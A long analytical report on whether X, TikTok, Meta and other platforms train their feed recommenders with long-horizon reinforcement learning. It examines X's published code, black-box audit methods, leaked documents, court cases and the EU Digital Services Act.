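*Multi-action prediction*, a page of third-party documentation, gives pseudo-code for this kind of loss. It is weak evidence about the live system because the pseudo-code may only reflect its writers' assumptions, and because the model it describes has 14 outputs, which fits the earlier releases better than the August release (about sixty outputs).

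Better evidence would have to come from the August training files. None of the main descriptions of the code covers the loss, so none supports the claim that X's training code has no reward for later steps. The May README explains what Phoenix predicts but gives no training objective. Antipov reports that the training code is there but doesn't describe its loss, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* follows a request through the ranking logic, filters and configuration. Readers of the code disagree even about simpler matters, such as the age limit on posts, so they could easily overlook a discount factor. Antipov says that the feed drops posts more than 48 hours old, whereas *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls a single cutoff too broad because different sources of posts have different limits.

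Phoenix still seems most likely to have been trained with ordinary supervised learning. It produces separate probabilities for named responses, and the company chooses how much each one counts. That arrangement would be less necessary in an RL system, which could learn a single value for each post. But engineers can combine supervised learning with RL, as YouTube's did in the SlateQ test.

Even a careful reading of the loss might not settle whether X uses reinforcement learning. X supplied synthetic data in place of its users' records and left out the code that builds each user's history of actions. A reader can see that the model learns to predict a column of numbers but not how X produces those numbers for the live model, and so could easily miss something like Pinterest's session label.

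### What the January critics asked for

Engadget interviewed three researchers after the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a false impression that outsiders could audit the platform. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, said X had provided the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model can pick up biases from its data no matter what its designers do.

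The August release resolved the complaint about redacted weights, but only part of Lazzaroni's complaint. Researchers have had a small trained model since May and can now train their own with X's code, but neither will behave like the live model. Foroughifar's request remains unmet, because researchers can use synthetic data to check that a program works, but not to find out what the live model has learned from real people.

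Thickstun also said that X was moving more of its decisions into neural networks that even its own engineers don't fully understand. Publishing more code does little to explain those decisions. In the example above, the weights of 0.5, 5, 20 and −234 are public, but the four probabilities would come from the live model. Without those probabilities, an outsider can't calculate the score of any real post.

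Lazzaroni's description of what had changed since 2023 was less accurate. He told Engadget that the old system scored posts by how many likes and shares they actually had, while the new one uses predictions. But PostEverywhere's list shows that the 2023 weights also applied to predicted actions. Phoenix changed how X makes these predictions, which isn't in itself a move towards RL.

The training code was more useful for answering the RL question than the data Foroughifar wanted. A reward for later visits in that code would be strong evidence of long-horizon training, since X has no obvious reason to publish an unflattering objective it doesn't use. Finding no such reward would be weaker evidence against such training, because the live system can differ from the published code.

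### Is this the code that X runs?

On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase with "no exceptions" after a security review. The News International reported in *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) that X would also invite outside reviewers to check that the public code matched the code on its servers. Musk repeated the promise of an audit ten days later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) that X had not yet named auditors or explained how the audit would work.

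The August release was narrower than promised. X described it as the code that affects a post's visibility in the main feed, and neither Slashdot nor Social Media Today mentions a completed audit. Several Slashdot readers doubted that X actually ran the public code. One, Rei, expected the general codebase to be genuine but not the "levers" that someone could pull on the live system. This distinction is sensible because inventing a large, working recommender for show would take a lot of work and be hard to keep consistent, whereas an engineer can change one number on a live server in minutes.

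Auditors could build the program from the public code and compare it with the version on X's servers, but they would also need to compare the settings and the trained model. Two copies of the same program will produce different feeds if one gives replies a weight of 5 and the other a weight of 50. X could arrange such an audit voluntarily, or a regulator with access to its systems could require one.

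The comparison is harder because X may run different versions for different users. Antipov says that some of the settings for promoting new authors depend on which experimental group a user is in. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a mechanism for withholding a fixed share of posts from viewers as an experiment, with the share currently set to zero, and a complete alternative scoring method that X has tested but switched off. Because a default setting applies only where nothing overrides it, X could turn on the bandit for one user in twenty without changing the public file.

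Outsiders also can't tell from the published weights how X chose them. X's explanation about rare responses accounts for the general pattern but not the exact values. The four negative weights in the table are 1.2 times 26, 36, 49 and 195, as if someone had raised a set of whole numbers by 20%. That would suggest that X's engineers have adjusted the weights, but it doesn't show what result they wanted.

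Suppose X gave some users a weight of 10 for copied links and others a weight of 20, then kept whichever weight brought more people back after two months. If 20 won, the file would show 20, and the training code could optimize only for short-term results, yet X would have chosen the feed for its long-term effect on users. Meta's bidding formula, whose settings were tuned with RL, presents a similar difficulty.

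Published code also goes out of date. Nearly three years passed between Twitter's first release and the one in January 2026. Further releases followed about 16 weeks later, in May, and 13 weeks after that, in August. Between the 2023 and August 2026 releases, the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5 and the weight on a report went from −369 to −234, while the weight on a like stayed at 0.5. X can also retrain Phoenix on newer data at any time, which would change what people see without changing the code.

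## Can outsiders detect reinforcement learning from what a feed shows?

Outsiders can't currently tell from a feed's recommendations whether its designers used reinforcement learning (RL). They can measure how quickly the feed adapts to a user and which actions it responds to. With a good experiment, they might also show that it trades immediate responses for later ones, but a supervised ranker can make that trade-off too. No published study appears to have tried to detect RL in a live feed from its recommendations. The relevant evidence comes from behavioural audits, in which researchers infer how a recommender works from what it shows to real or artificial accounts, but they designed those audits to answer other questions.

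### Four ways to study a feed

Many audits use sock puppets, which are accounts controlled by a program. The researchers decide what each account watches, likes and follows, so they can change one behaviour at a time. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* to repeat two earlier audits. They ran bots in pairs, in sessions of 250 videos about a day apart. In some pairs, one bot also liked videos, followed creators or watched certain videos for longer. Watching videos for longer had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier audits had found that following creators did.

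The change may partly reflect a fault in the method. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' records from TikTok under EU data-protection law, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received them. Even without this problem, the audit could show only which actions influence the feed, not what the recommender's training rewards.

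Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how fast the feed adapts. Their bots rewatched and liked videos about gaming or food and followed the creators. On average, TikTok began showing noticeably more gaming videos after about 66 videos, and more food videos after 140. Gaming made up 67% of what the gaming bots saw, and food made up 52% of what the food bots saw. Such fast adaptation could come from a system that learns by trial and error, but also from an ordinary ranker that takes the user's recent history as an input, which would adapt without any retraining.

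Auditors also need to know what would have happened without the recommender. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions in which some bots built their networks from the suggestions and others ignored them. The bots that ignored them ended up with more homogeneous networks. Without that comparison, an auditor might have blamed the recommender for homogeneity that users' own choices would produce.

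Donated data avoids the artificial behaviour of bots. EU law lets people request their own records, which they can pass to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), one of the audits that Mosnar's team repeated, used records of 9.2 million views by 347 TikTok users. The researchers examined the first 1,000 videos viewed by each of 220 users. They labelled a video "exploit" if they could link it to the user's earlier behaviour, for example if it shared a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked, and "explore" if they found no link.

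A little over half of the videos had such a link, compared with about 20% when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They concluded that TikTok used people's known interests to choose 30–50% of these early videos. They suggested that TikTok might show the others to learn more about users, or to retain them by offering something outside their known interests. The second explanation involves a longer-term aim, and is the closest any of these audits comes to the question of planning, but the records don't distinguish between the two. Some "explore" videos may also be personalised in ways that hashtags miss. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) uses two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food, to show how unreliable hashtags can be.

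A browser extension can change a feed as well as record it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. The researchers' extension intercepted the top 30–50 items from a platform and passed them to a server, which could reorder, remove or add items before the user saw them. For six months from September 2024, participants got either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives. The extension recorded 196 million items and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. On average, the alternatives increased active time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day.

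Reranking a feed with an extension gives good evidence of how a different ranking affects people. It reveals little about how the platforms trained their own rankers, because the extension acts only after those rankers have ordered the feed. But the same tool could randomly withhold an item and record what the platform recommends next, which would be much more useful for detecting planning.

Some platforms also give researchers an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) combined Twitter's API with audit accounts. Each account logged in twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022 and collected the first 50 posts from both its algorithmic feed and its chronological one. The API then supplied the full details of those posts. Comparing the two feeds shows what the algorithm changed,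 but the API provided no information about how the algorithm worked. Mosnar and colleagues make the same point about platform APIs in general. An API would reveal more about training if it also returned the items the platform had considered but rejected, with their scores.

### How different systems make the same recommendation

Better data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that different training methods can produce the same feed. In the earlier example, long-horizon RL shows item B (click probability 0.3) before item A (0.5), because seeing B raises the chance of later clicks to 0.7. Suppose that engineers instead train a supervised ranker to predict both the immediate click and the discounted clicks over the next two steps. The later clicks come to 0.855 after A and 1.197 after B, and the ranker combines the two predictions:

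score = P(click now) + *w* × (predicted later clicks).

A scores 0.5 + 0.855*w*, and B scores 0.3 + 1.197*w*. B comes out ahead once *w* exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.342, or about 0.585. When *w* is 1, the scores are 1.355 and 1.497, exactly the totals that long-horizon RL compares. Someone who sees B at the top of the feed can't tell which system put it there, and there are other possibilities:

| System | Why it might show B first |
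|---|---|
| Long-horizon RL with γ = 0.9 | B leads to more clicks in total |
| Supervised ranker with *w* above 0.585 | Engineers gave enough weight to later clicks |
| Model that simulates the session before choosing | B has the best simulated total |
| Contextual bandit | It is still uncertain about B's click rate |
| Myopic ranker with a diversity rule | The user has just seen several items like A |
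| Myopic ranker combined with an auction | An advertiser's bid adds more than 0.2 to B's score |

The third possibility comes from Matveev and colleagues, who used a model of users' responses to simulate what might follow each recommendation. Choosing the item with the best simulated outcome raised the predicted long-term return without further training. The possibilities can also overlap. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes using RL to bias an auction towards long-run engagement, so an item's position in a feed could reflect both an advertiser's bid and a policy learned through RL.

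Seeing B is still weak evidence for RL if RL makes B more likely. Suppose an auditor gives long-horizon RL a 20% chance at first, and expects to see B 80% of the time under RL and 40% of the time otherwise. These figures are invented. After seeing B, the chance of RL is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 33%.

Seeing B again adds much less evidence, because whatever led the system to show B the first time will probably lead it to show B again. Seeing A doesn't rule out RL either, because an RL system also shows A if γ is low enough.

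Outsiders can also learn little from the systems around the ranker. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, the paper on YouTube's SlateQ test, explains how a company can turn a myopic recommender into a long-horizon one by building on its existing systems for logging, training and serving. Both versions predict a score for each item and sort the items by that score.

One possible test, based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering, is to compare the live policy with one trained on users whose preferences can't change. In the example, if B works by changing tastes, the second policy would show A, because B would lose its only advantage. But outsiders can't train that second policy.

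Using bots, whose tastes change only if their programmers change them, doesn't solve this problem, because the recommender learned from people. Suppose a bot clicks A 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, whatever it has seen. A long-horizon recommender would still show it B first, because people with similar histories click more after seeing B. The recommender would learn to treat bots differently only if they made up a substantial share of its training data.

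Outsiders can use published code to build a rough approximation of X's recommender. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs the platform's 2023 pipeline and also tests the weights that X published in August 2026. An auditor could build a myopic ranker this way and look for posts that the live feed places much higher than the ranker does. Such differences could come from planning, but they could also arise because the auditor lacks X's trained model and user data. Bekavac and Mayer also describe how X removes some posts before and after ranking, such as those that are old or already seen, and then mixes in advertisements and other modules. Krauth observes in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (2022) that such multi-stage systems are much harder to analyse as a whole than in parts.

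### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a system's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Using it to audit a feed runs into the same difficulty. Showing B first is the best choice for a system that earns 1 per click and has a γ of 0.9, but also for a completely myopic system that earns an extra 0.21 for showing B. An auditor who knows neither the reward nor the horizon can't work out both from the choice of B.

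Researchers have used the method for purposes other than discovering an existing platform's reward. *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation* (2020) uses it to build a recommender without specifying a reward in advance. The related field of inverse game theory deals with several decision-makers at once. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) describes its aim as finding utility functions that could have generated the observed behaviour, though more than one may fit.

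*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that relies on experiments instead of passive observation. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one with probability 0.9. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The mouse counts as an agent because it would start going left if it learned that the experimenters now usually put the cheese there. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not count, because it would not move if the pipe were wider.

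For a feed, the equivalent experiment would change how recommendations affect users, then check whether the recommendations change. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained RL policy usually won't adapt, because it is frozen. The training process does adapt, so the auditor would have to wait for the platform to retrain its recommender. Retraining would also adapt the supervised ranker that predicts later clicks, so the experiment can't reveal whether a system uses RL. It can reveal whether the system's recommendations depend on their later effects, which matters more to anyone worried about manipulation.

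*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a more precise procedure. The procedure varies the mix of two situations until a system changes its decision, then uses the switching point to work out part of the causal model behind that decision. Suppose an auditor could reduce the click rate that follows B, which starts at 0.7. Long-horizon RL with a γ of 0.9 would switch from B to A when that rate fell below about 0.617. With a γ of 0.7 it would switch at about 0.668, so the auditor could infer the horizon from the switching point. A myopic ranker would show A throughout. But the auditor would need to know what the system maximises and see its decision in each situation. Outsiders can do neither for a commercial feed, and they can't adjust how strongly a video affects millions of people.

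### Weak recommendations that pay off later

One possible sign of planning is a run of recommendations that users seldom respond to, followed by higher engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender produced this pattern when it showed left-wing users right-wing items before returning to left-wing ones.

TikTok's feed has shown a similar pattern, probably for a different reason. Mosnar and colleagues programmed some bots to like videos on chosen topics. The share of videos on those topics fell until the bots had seen roughly 1,000 videos. It then rose sharply and overtook the share for bots that had watched such videos for longer. The researchers thought TikTok was exploring first and later using what it had learned, but the missing likes make even that explanation uncertain. The simpler recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which also explored first, could produce the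 same pattern without planning.

Advertising is another explanation. Platforms are paid to show advertisements, so they may show some that few people want. About one in four videos in Mosnar and colleagues' audit was an advertisement. Auditors can remove labelled advertisements from their data, but they can't remove every post that a company has decided to promote.

Three steps would help auditors separate planning from these alternatives. They could first study accounts with long, stable histories, where exploration should be less useful because the recommender already has plenty of data on the user's tastes. They could then use a browser extension to hide the weak item from a random half of participants. If engagement rose just as much without it, the item was not the cause. Finally, they could repeat this test for many items and check whether, among items with the same immediate click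 rate, the platform favours those with the largest later effects. Exploration and advertising would not normally produce that preference.

The second and third steps would need a very large study. If researchers divided 9,386 people into two equal groups and gave each person one chance to click, they could reliably detect a rise in the click rate from 30% to about 32.7%, but not a much smaller one. Repeated measurements would help, though the effect of one video might be tiny. *PrefRec* (2022), a paper on training recommenders for long-term engagement, says it is very hard even in that setting to relate a change in long-term engagement to a single recommendation.

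A cheaper experiment could vary how long bots stay. In the A and B example, A is the better first choice if the session has two recommendations, and B is better if it has three. An auditor could run two groups of bots that respond identically, except that one group always leaves early. A recommender that plans within a session and can predict when the user will leave should give up immediate reward for later reward less often with the bots that leave early. An ordinary bandit isn't designed to account for how much of the session remains, and a diversity rule usually depends on what the user has already seen.

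Even so, a difference between the groups would not be conclusive, because people who leave quickly may also have different tastes, and a myopic ranker could have learned that from their histories. The bots would need identical histories within each session up to the point of an early exit, and the auditor would need to check that people with short and long sessions respond similarly to the items. A null result would not rule out a longer horizon either. Kuaishou's retention system was rewarded when people returned to the app, so it might choose items for their later effect even for someone whose visits were short.

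### Does the order matter?

A planned sequence should work less well if someone disrupts it. Masood and colleagues came close to testing this by having 68 people browse their own TikTok feeds for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension hid a small, random fraction of the videos without the participants' knowledge, and their experience quickly got worse.

This suggests that TikTok's sequence has some value beyond the individual videos, but it doesn't show that TikTok was planning to change anyone. A diversity rule might have placed a cooking video between two football videos, and hiding the cooking video would bring the football videos together. The extension might also have made the feed feel less smooth, although the researchers asked participants to rate the quality of the network and interface. They say they were not trying to reverse-engineer TikTok's algorithm.

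They also found that recommendations did not reflect what users had just done. One possible reason is that TikTok chooses several videos at once. If so, the recommender could arrange each batch for variety without accounting for how the first video might change a person's response to the fifth.

Baumann and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how much each recommendation depends on the one before. Once the feed had adapted to the gaming bots' interest, the chance that the next video would be about gaming was 68.4% after a gaming video and 67.0% after any other video. For food, the figures were 56.0% and 49.7%. The previous video's topic was therefore a weak predictor of the next video's topic, especially for gaming. These figures can't rule out a longer-term strategy whose effects might take many recommendations to appear. A more flexible analysis of the TikTok data found phases with different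 rates of on-topic videos, mostly for the food bots, but it did not connect the phases to any change in the bots' interests.

A better experiment would show two groups the same videos in different orders. One group would get the platform's order, and the other would get a random order with the same spacing between similar topics and creators. If both groups responded equally well, a diversity rule would be enough to explain the benefit. If the platform's order did worse at first and better later, planning would become more plausible. Auditors would still have to repeat the experiment with many sets of videos, because a few good sequences could occur by chance.

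Evidence for planning would come from the platform's choice to show B when A would have got more clicks. A change in what it recommends after B is weaker evidence, because almost any personalised ranker takes into account that someone has watched B when it chooses the next item.

### When users become easier to influence

The test suggested by Kenton and colleagues' definition requires a change in how easily recommendations can influence people. Outsiders can't make that change for a whole platform, but events sometimes might. For example, people may be more open to new political sources before an election. Suppose a platform retrained its recommender during the campaign and began showing more items like B, even though people were no more likely to click B immediately. That would be difficult to explain if the recommender considered only immediate clicks.

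During an election, creators also post more about politics, people's existing interests shift, and the platform may change its rules. Mosnar and colleagues warn that even audits started a few days apart can reach different findings because the popularity of content has changed. A convincing study would need a comparison country without an election and a fixed set of items whose immediate and later effects had been measured beforehand. If the recommender was responding to users' openness to influence, it should promote items with large later effects more than equally clickable items without them. Stray and colleagues recorded feeds before and after the 2024 US election, but their experiment compared alternative rankings, not countries with and without an election.

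Auditors could instead try to create the change with bots. They could program one group to become keener after seeing B and another to stay the same, then see whether the platform began showing B more often to accounts like those in the first group. This would take enough bots to influence the platform's training, and that many might also distort real people's recommendations, which would be hard to justify.

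*AutoLike* (2025), a tool for auditing TikTok, might make such experiments more efficient. It uses RL to learn which actions, such as liking or watching, steer an account's feed towards a chosen topic and sentiment. This RL is part of the auditing tool, so the tool's success is not evidence that TikTok uses RL. An auditor could adapt the approach to search for account histories that lead a platform to show unusually weak recommendations, then test those cases more carefully.

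### The limits of black-box audits

All these methods give auditors black-box access, meaning they can see what a system produces but not how it works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Black-box access provides direct evidence about the system and lets auditors query it repeatedly, whatever its design.

Repeated queries are less useful for a feed, because each video a bot watches changes its history and the available videos keep changing too. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two TikTok bots that behaved identically at the same time, the bots' feeds were on average only 10% similar by hashtag, compared with 35% in an earlier audit. Auditors therefore need many matched accounts to distinguish the effect of a deliberate change from ordinary variation. The size of the effect also depends on how they measure similarity.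 A bot's location had a very large effect on its feed under a strict measure of hashtag similarity, but a smaller one under a looser measure, with feeds about 80–90% similar for bots in the same country and about 65% similar for bots in different countries.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits require more than querying a system and observing its outputs. Even white-box access, which lets auditors examine the model itself, might not reveal whether a recommender uses reinforcement learning, since a ranker trained for long-term results can have the same structure as one trained for immediate results. Records of the training labels and rewards would show this much more directly than a copy of the model.

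A platform may also treat auditors' accounts differently from ordinary ones. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit. They suspected that faulty proxy servers, meant to make the bots appear to be in particular countries, had exposed some of them. A platform that can recognise bots well enough to ban them could also give them a different feed, though the bans do not show that TikTok gives auditors a more flattering one.

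Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing bots' feeds with records donated by real people, and by testing the version of the product that most people use. Earlier TikTok audits relied mainly on the website, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) developed a method for auditing the mobile app and used it to study whether the app's controls change what users see.

Before trying to detect planning on a live platform, researchers could check whether their tests work on a recommender whose design they know. WatchLens, the software that Kim and Lee built for experiments with volunteers, records each recommendation's position and the policy that produced it. One team could use it to run several myopic and long-horizon recommenders, including supervised ones that predict later clicks. A second team would try to identify them from the feeds alone. If the second team failed even with a fixed set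 of videos and a complete record of what everyone saw, the same tests would be unlikely to work on TikTok.

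## What have leaks, courts and regulators brought out?

Leaks and lawsuits have revealed a good deal about what platforms want from their users, such as more visits and more time in the app, but very little about how the companies train their recommenders. Reinforcement learning (RL) hardly comes up in either. Regulators in the European Union and China have the power to ask about training, but most of what they learn stays confidential.

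### What the leaked documents describe

In December 2021, Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal TikTok document called "TikTok Algo 101". Engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the feed to colleagues without technical training. They gave the company's ultimate goal as more daily active users. To get there, they wrote, TikTok optimised for retention, meaning whether people come back, and for time spent. They also gave a simplified formula for scoring each video:

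score = P(like) · V(like) + P(comment) · V(comment) + E(play time) · V(play time) + P(play) · V(play)

Here P is a predicted probability, E is the predicted viewing time, and V is the value that TikTok puts on each response.

Every term in the equation measures the response to one video, although the goals concern what users do over days and weeks. TikTok could connect the two without RL by choosing the values of V that bring the most people back. The engineers also worried that users would get bored, and suggested lowering a video's score if the user had already seen others with the same tag that day. A recommender that planned over a whole session would have less need for such a rule, because boredom would lower its later rewards. This is modest evidence that the ranker in the document was myopic, though the engineers noted that the real equation was much more complicated.

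Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a far larger set of documents to The Wall Street Journal and US authorities in 2021. They included the point values in Facebook's 2018 formula. According to the Journal, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The Washington Post later reported that Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, after its data scientists found that posts that received it were more likely to contain misinformation. In that case, people noticed a long-run effect of the formula and corrected it by hand.

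Facebook's ranking also gave a post credit for the engagement it was likely to get after users reshared it. This engagement comes later, but from people other than the user who first sees the post. The credit raises the ranking of posts that are likely to spread, whether or not they change that user's tastes.

Press coverage of both leaks described weighted predictions and did not report an RL feed. For Facebook, that is weak evidence against RL, because Haugen had worked on misinformation and chose documents about harm rather than training methods. The coverage also did not mention the RL notification system that Facebook's engineers had described in a paper three years earlier.

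### What the court cases have put on record

Lawsuits over harm to young people have produced more recent documents. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok with many passages blacked out, but Kentucky Public Radio found that it could read them by copying and pasting the text. NPR reported that TikTok had found in its own research that a person is likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers pointed out that videos can be as short as eight seconds, so this could take less than 35 minutes.

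The same passages covered a tool that reminds teenagers to limit their screen time. It had reduced their average daily use from 108.5 to 107 minutes. TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively from outdated documents.

These passages show that TikTok had studied how its product changes people's behaviour, which platforms seldom disclose. They don't show whether the recommender was rewarded for causing those changes. A habit that forms in 35 minutes could raise the reward of an RL system with a horizon of a few hours, like YouTube's in 2018, but it would also increase use of a myopic feed whose designers had never thought about habits.

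A Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame in a case about young users' addiction to social media. Meta appealed in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). At the trial in February, the plaintiff's lawyer showed Mark Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

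Tennessee took Meta to trial over a different claim, that the company had hidden what it knew. The state's attorney general told jurors that employees had seen evidence of harm in the company's research but that a public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. The testimony most relevant to recommenders came from Instagram's top data scientist, who said the company's goal was more sessions by teenagers, not more time in the app, but admitted that time had been rising too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*.

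The two goals are closer than they sound. If a teenager goes from three 20-minute sessions a day to six 12-minute ones, each visit is shorter but daily use rises from 60 minutes to 72. Increasing sessions also means influencing later behaviour, since people have to come back. Instagram could pursue that goal with long-horizon RL, as Kuaishou did, or without RL, as Pinterest did. The testimony describes a goal that would suit a long-horizon recommender, but it doesn't show that Instagram uses one.

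The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm also testified, and could presumably have explained how Meta trains it. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* focuses instead on the testimony that protecting children also protects Meta's profits. Lawyers concentrate on such matters partly because of what their claims require. Tennessee had to persuade jurors that Meta concealed harm, and injured users have to show that a product was negligently designed. Neither has to prove that a ranker counted rewards from later steps.

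In the complaints, lawyers often use "reinforcement" in the psychological sense, for rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals and keep people checking, as a slot machine does. A feed can have that effect whether or not engineers trained it by RL, so the word alone doesn't show that a platform uses RL.

Many cases also end before the evidence is complete. Meta settled with a Kentucky school district in May 2026, less than a month before the trial. YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled the same case, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories less than ten days into a trial that could have lasted through October. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Tennessee's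 case also ended in a settlement, after a trial in which Meta's own documents were central, according to Hall's *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit* (2026). In October, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

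In New Mexico's case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). An order that compensates for harm doesn't need to describe how the recommender learns.

### What the Digital Services Act lets people ask

The EU's Digital Services Act gives different groups different rights to information. Except for Article 27, the provisions in the table apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.

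| Provision | Who learns | What they can learn | How it protects trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Every user | The most significant criteria behind recommendations, and the reasons for their relative importance | No special exception, but it requires little detail |
| Article 40(3) | The Commission and the regulator in the company's home country | An explanation of the recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing | Regulators must take account of confidentiality |
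| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them | The company can ask the regulator to change a request |
| Article 69 | Commission inspectors and experts they bring | Access to, and explanations of, algorithms, IT systems and business practices | Inspectors have a duty of professional secrecy |
| Article 72 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Access to, and explanations of, databases and algorithms | The same duty applies |

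No article of the Digital Services Act uses the words "reinforcement learning". But a recommender's training method is part of its design, so a regulator could ask about it under Article 40(3) and would have good grounds to expect an answer. Article 27 gives users no such right.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had published to comply with Article 27. The report comes from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute that included Narayanan and Stray. The companies gave fairly detailed lists of the signals they used, but only TikTok and Snap said anything about which signals counted most, and both put engagement first. The companies said less about their predictions, and nothing about the metrics they used to judge whether a recommender was succeeding.

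Article 40(4) could give a few researchers access to more information. They apply to the regulator in the company's home country, which is Ireland for most of the big American platforms and for TikTok. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure, and willing to publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, list examples of data that researchers might request, including data used to personalise recommendations and results of A/B tests. A test comparing a myopic ranker with a long-horizon one would be more informative than experiments with any number of bots.

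Only regulators have a right to an explanation, though, so researchers might have to work out the training method from the data the article gives them, for instance by noticing that a label called "engagement" adds up a week of activity. The rules also require platforms to supply documentation such as codebooks, which could make this easier. A platform that thinks a request endangers its trade secrets has 15 days to ask for an amendment and must propose another way to meet the request's purpose. The regulator decides, so the platform can't veto the request.

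Researchers are unlikely to get training labels quickly, because they have had trouble getting even public data, which is much less sensitive. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data.

### The cases against X and TikTok

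The Commission has gone further with X's recommender. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents about the recommender and recent changes to it, and for access to some of X's technical interfaces. It also ordered X to keep documents about changes to the design and functioning of its algorithms until the end of 2025. In January 2026, six days after X published its new feed code, the Commission extended the inquiry to cover the move to a recommender based on Grok.

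Documents from that period could show how X trained Phoenix, a question that X's published code leaves open, because engineers usually state in their plans and test reports what a new model is meant to improve. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has read the documents for this purpose.

The European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender made TikTok's design addictive. It issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the For You feed's "rabbit holes" on 6 November. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), counts the November finding as the fifth against TikTok and notes that the company has so far escaped far-reaching consequences. The first two concerned TikTok's advertising library and researchers' access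 to data.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a rabbit-hole effect in which the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. The European Commission wrote that this can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Using bots, Baumann and colleagues found the same kind of adaptation with gaming and food. A ranker trained with or without RL could produce this adaptation, and the Commission's announcement doesn't name a training method.

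The Commission's legal argument doesn't depend on TikTok using an RL recommender. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed its recommender's risks, as Article 34 requires, or taken effective measures against them, as Article 35 requires. A platform can fail to meet both requirements with any kind of ranker, so the Commission could win the case without the public learning whether TikTok uses RL.

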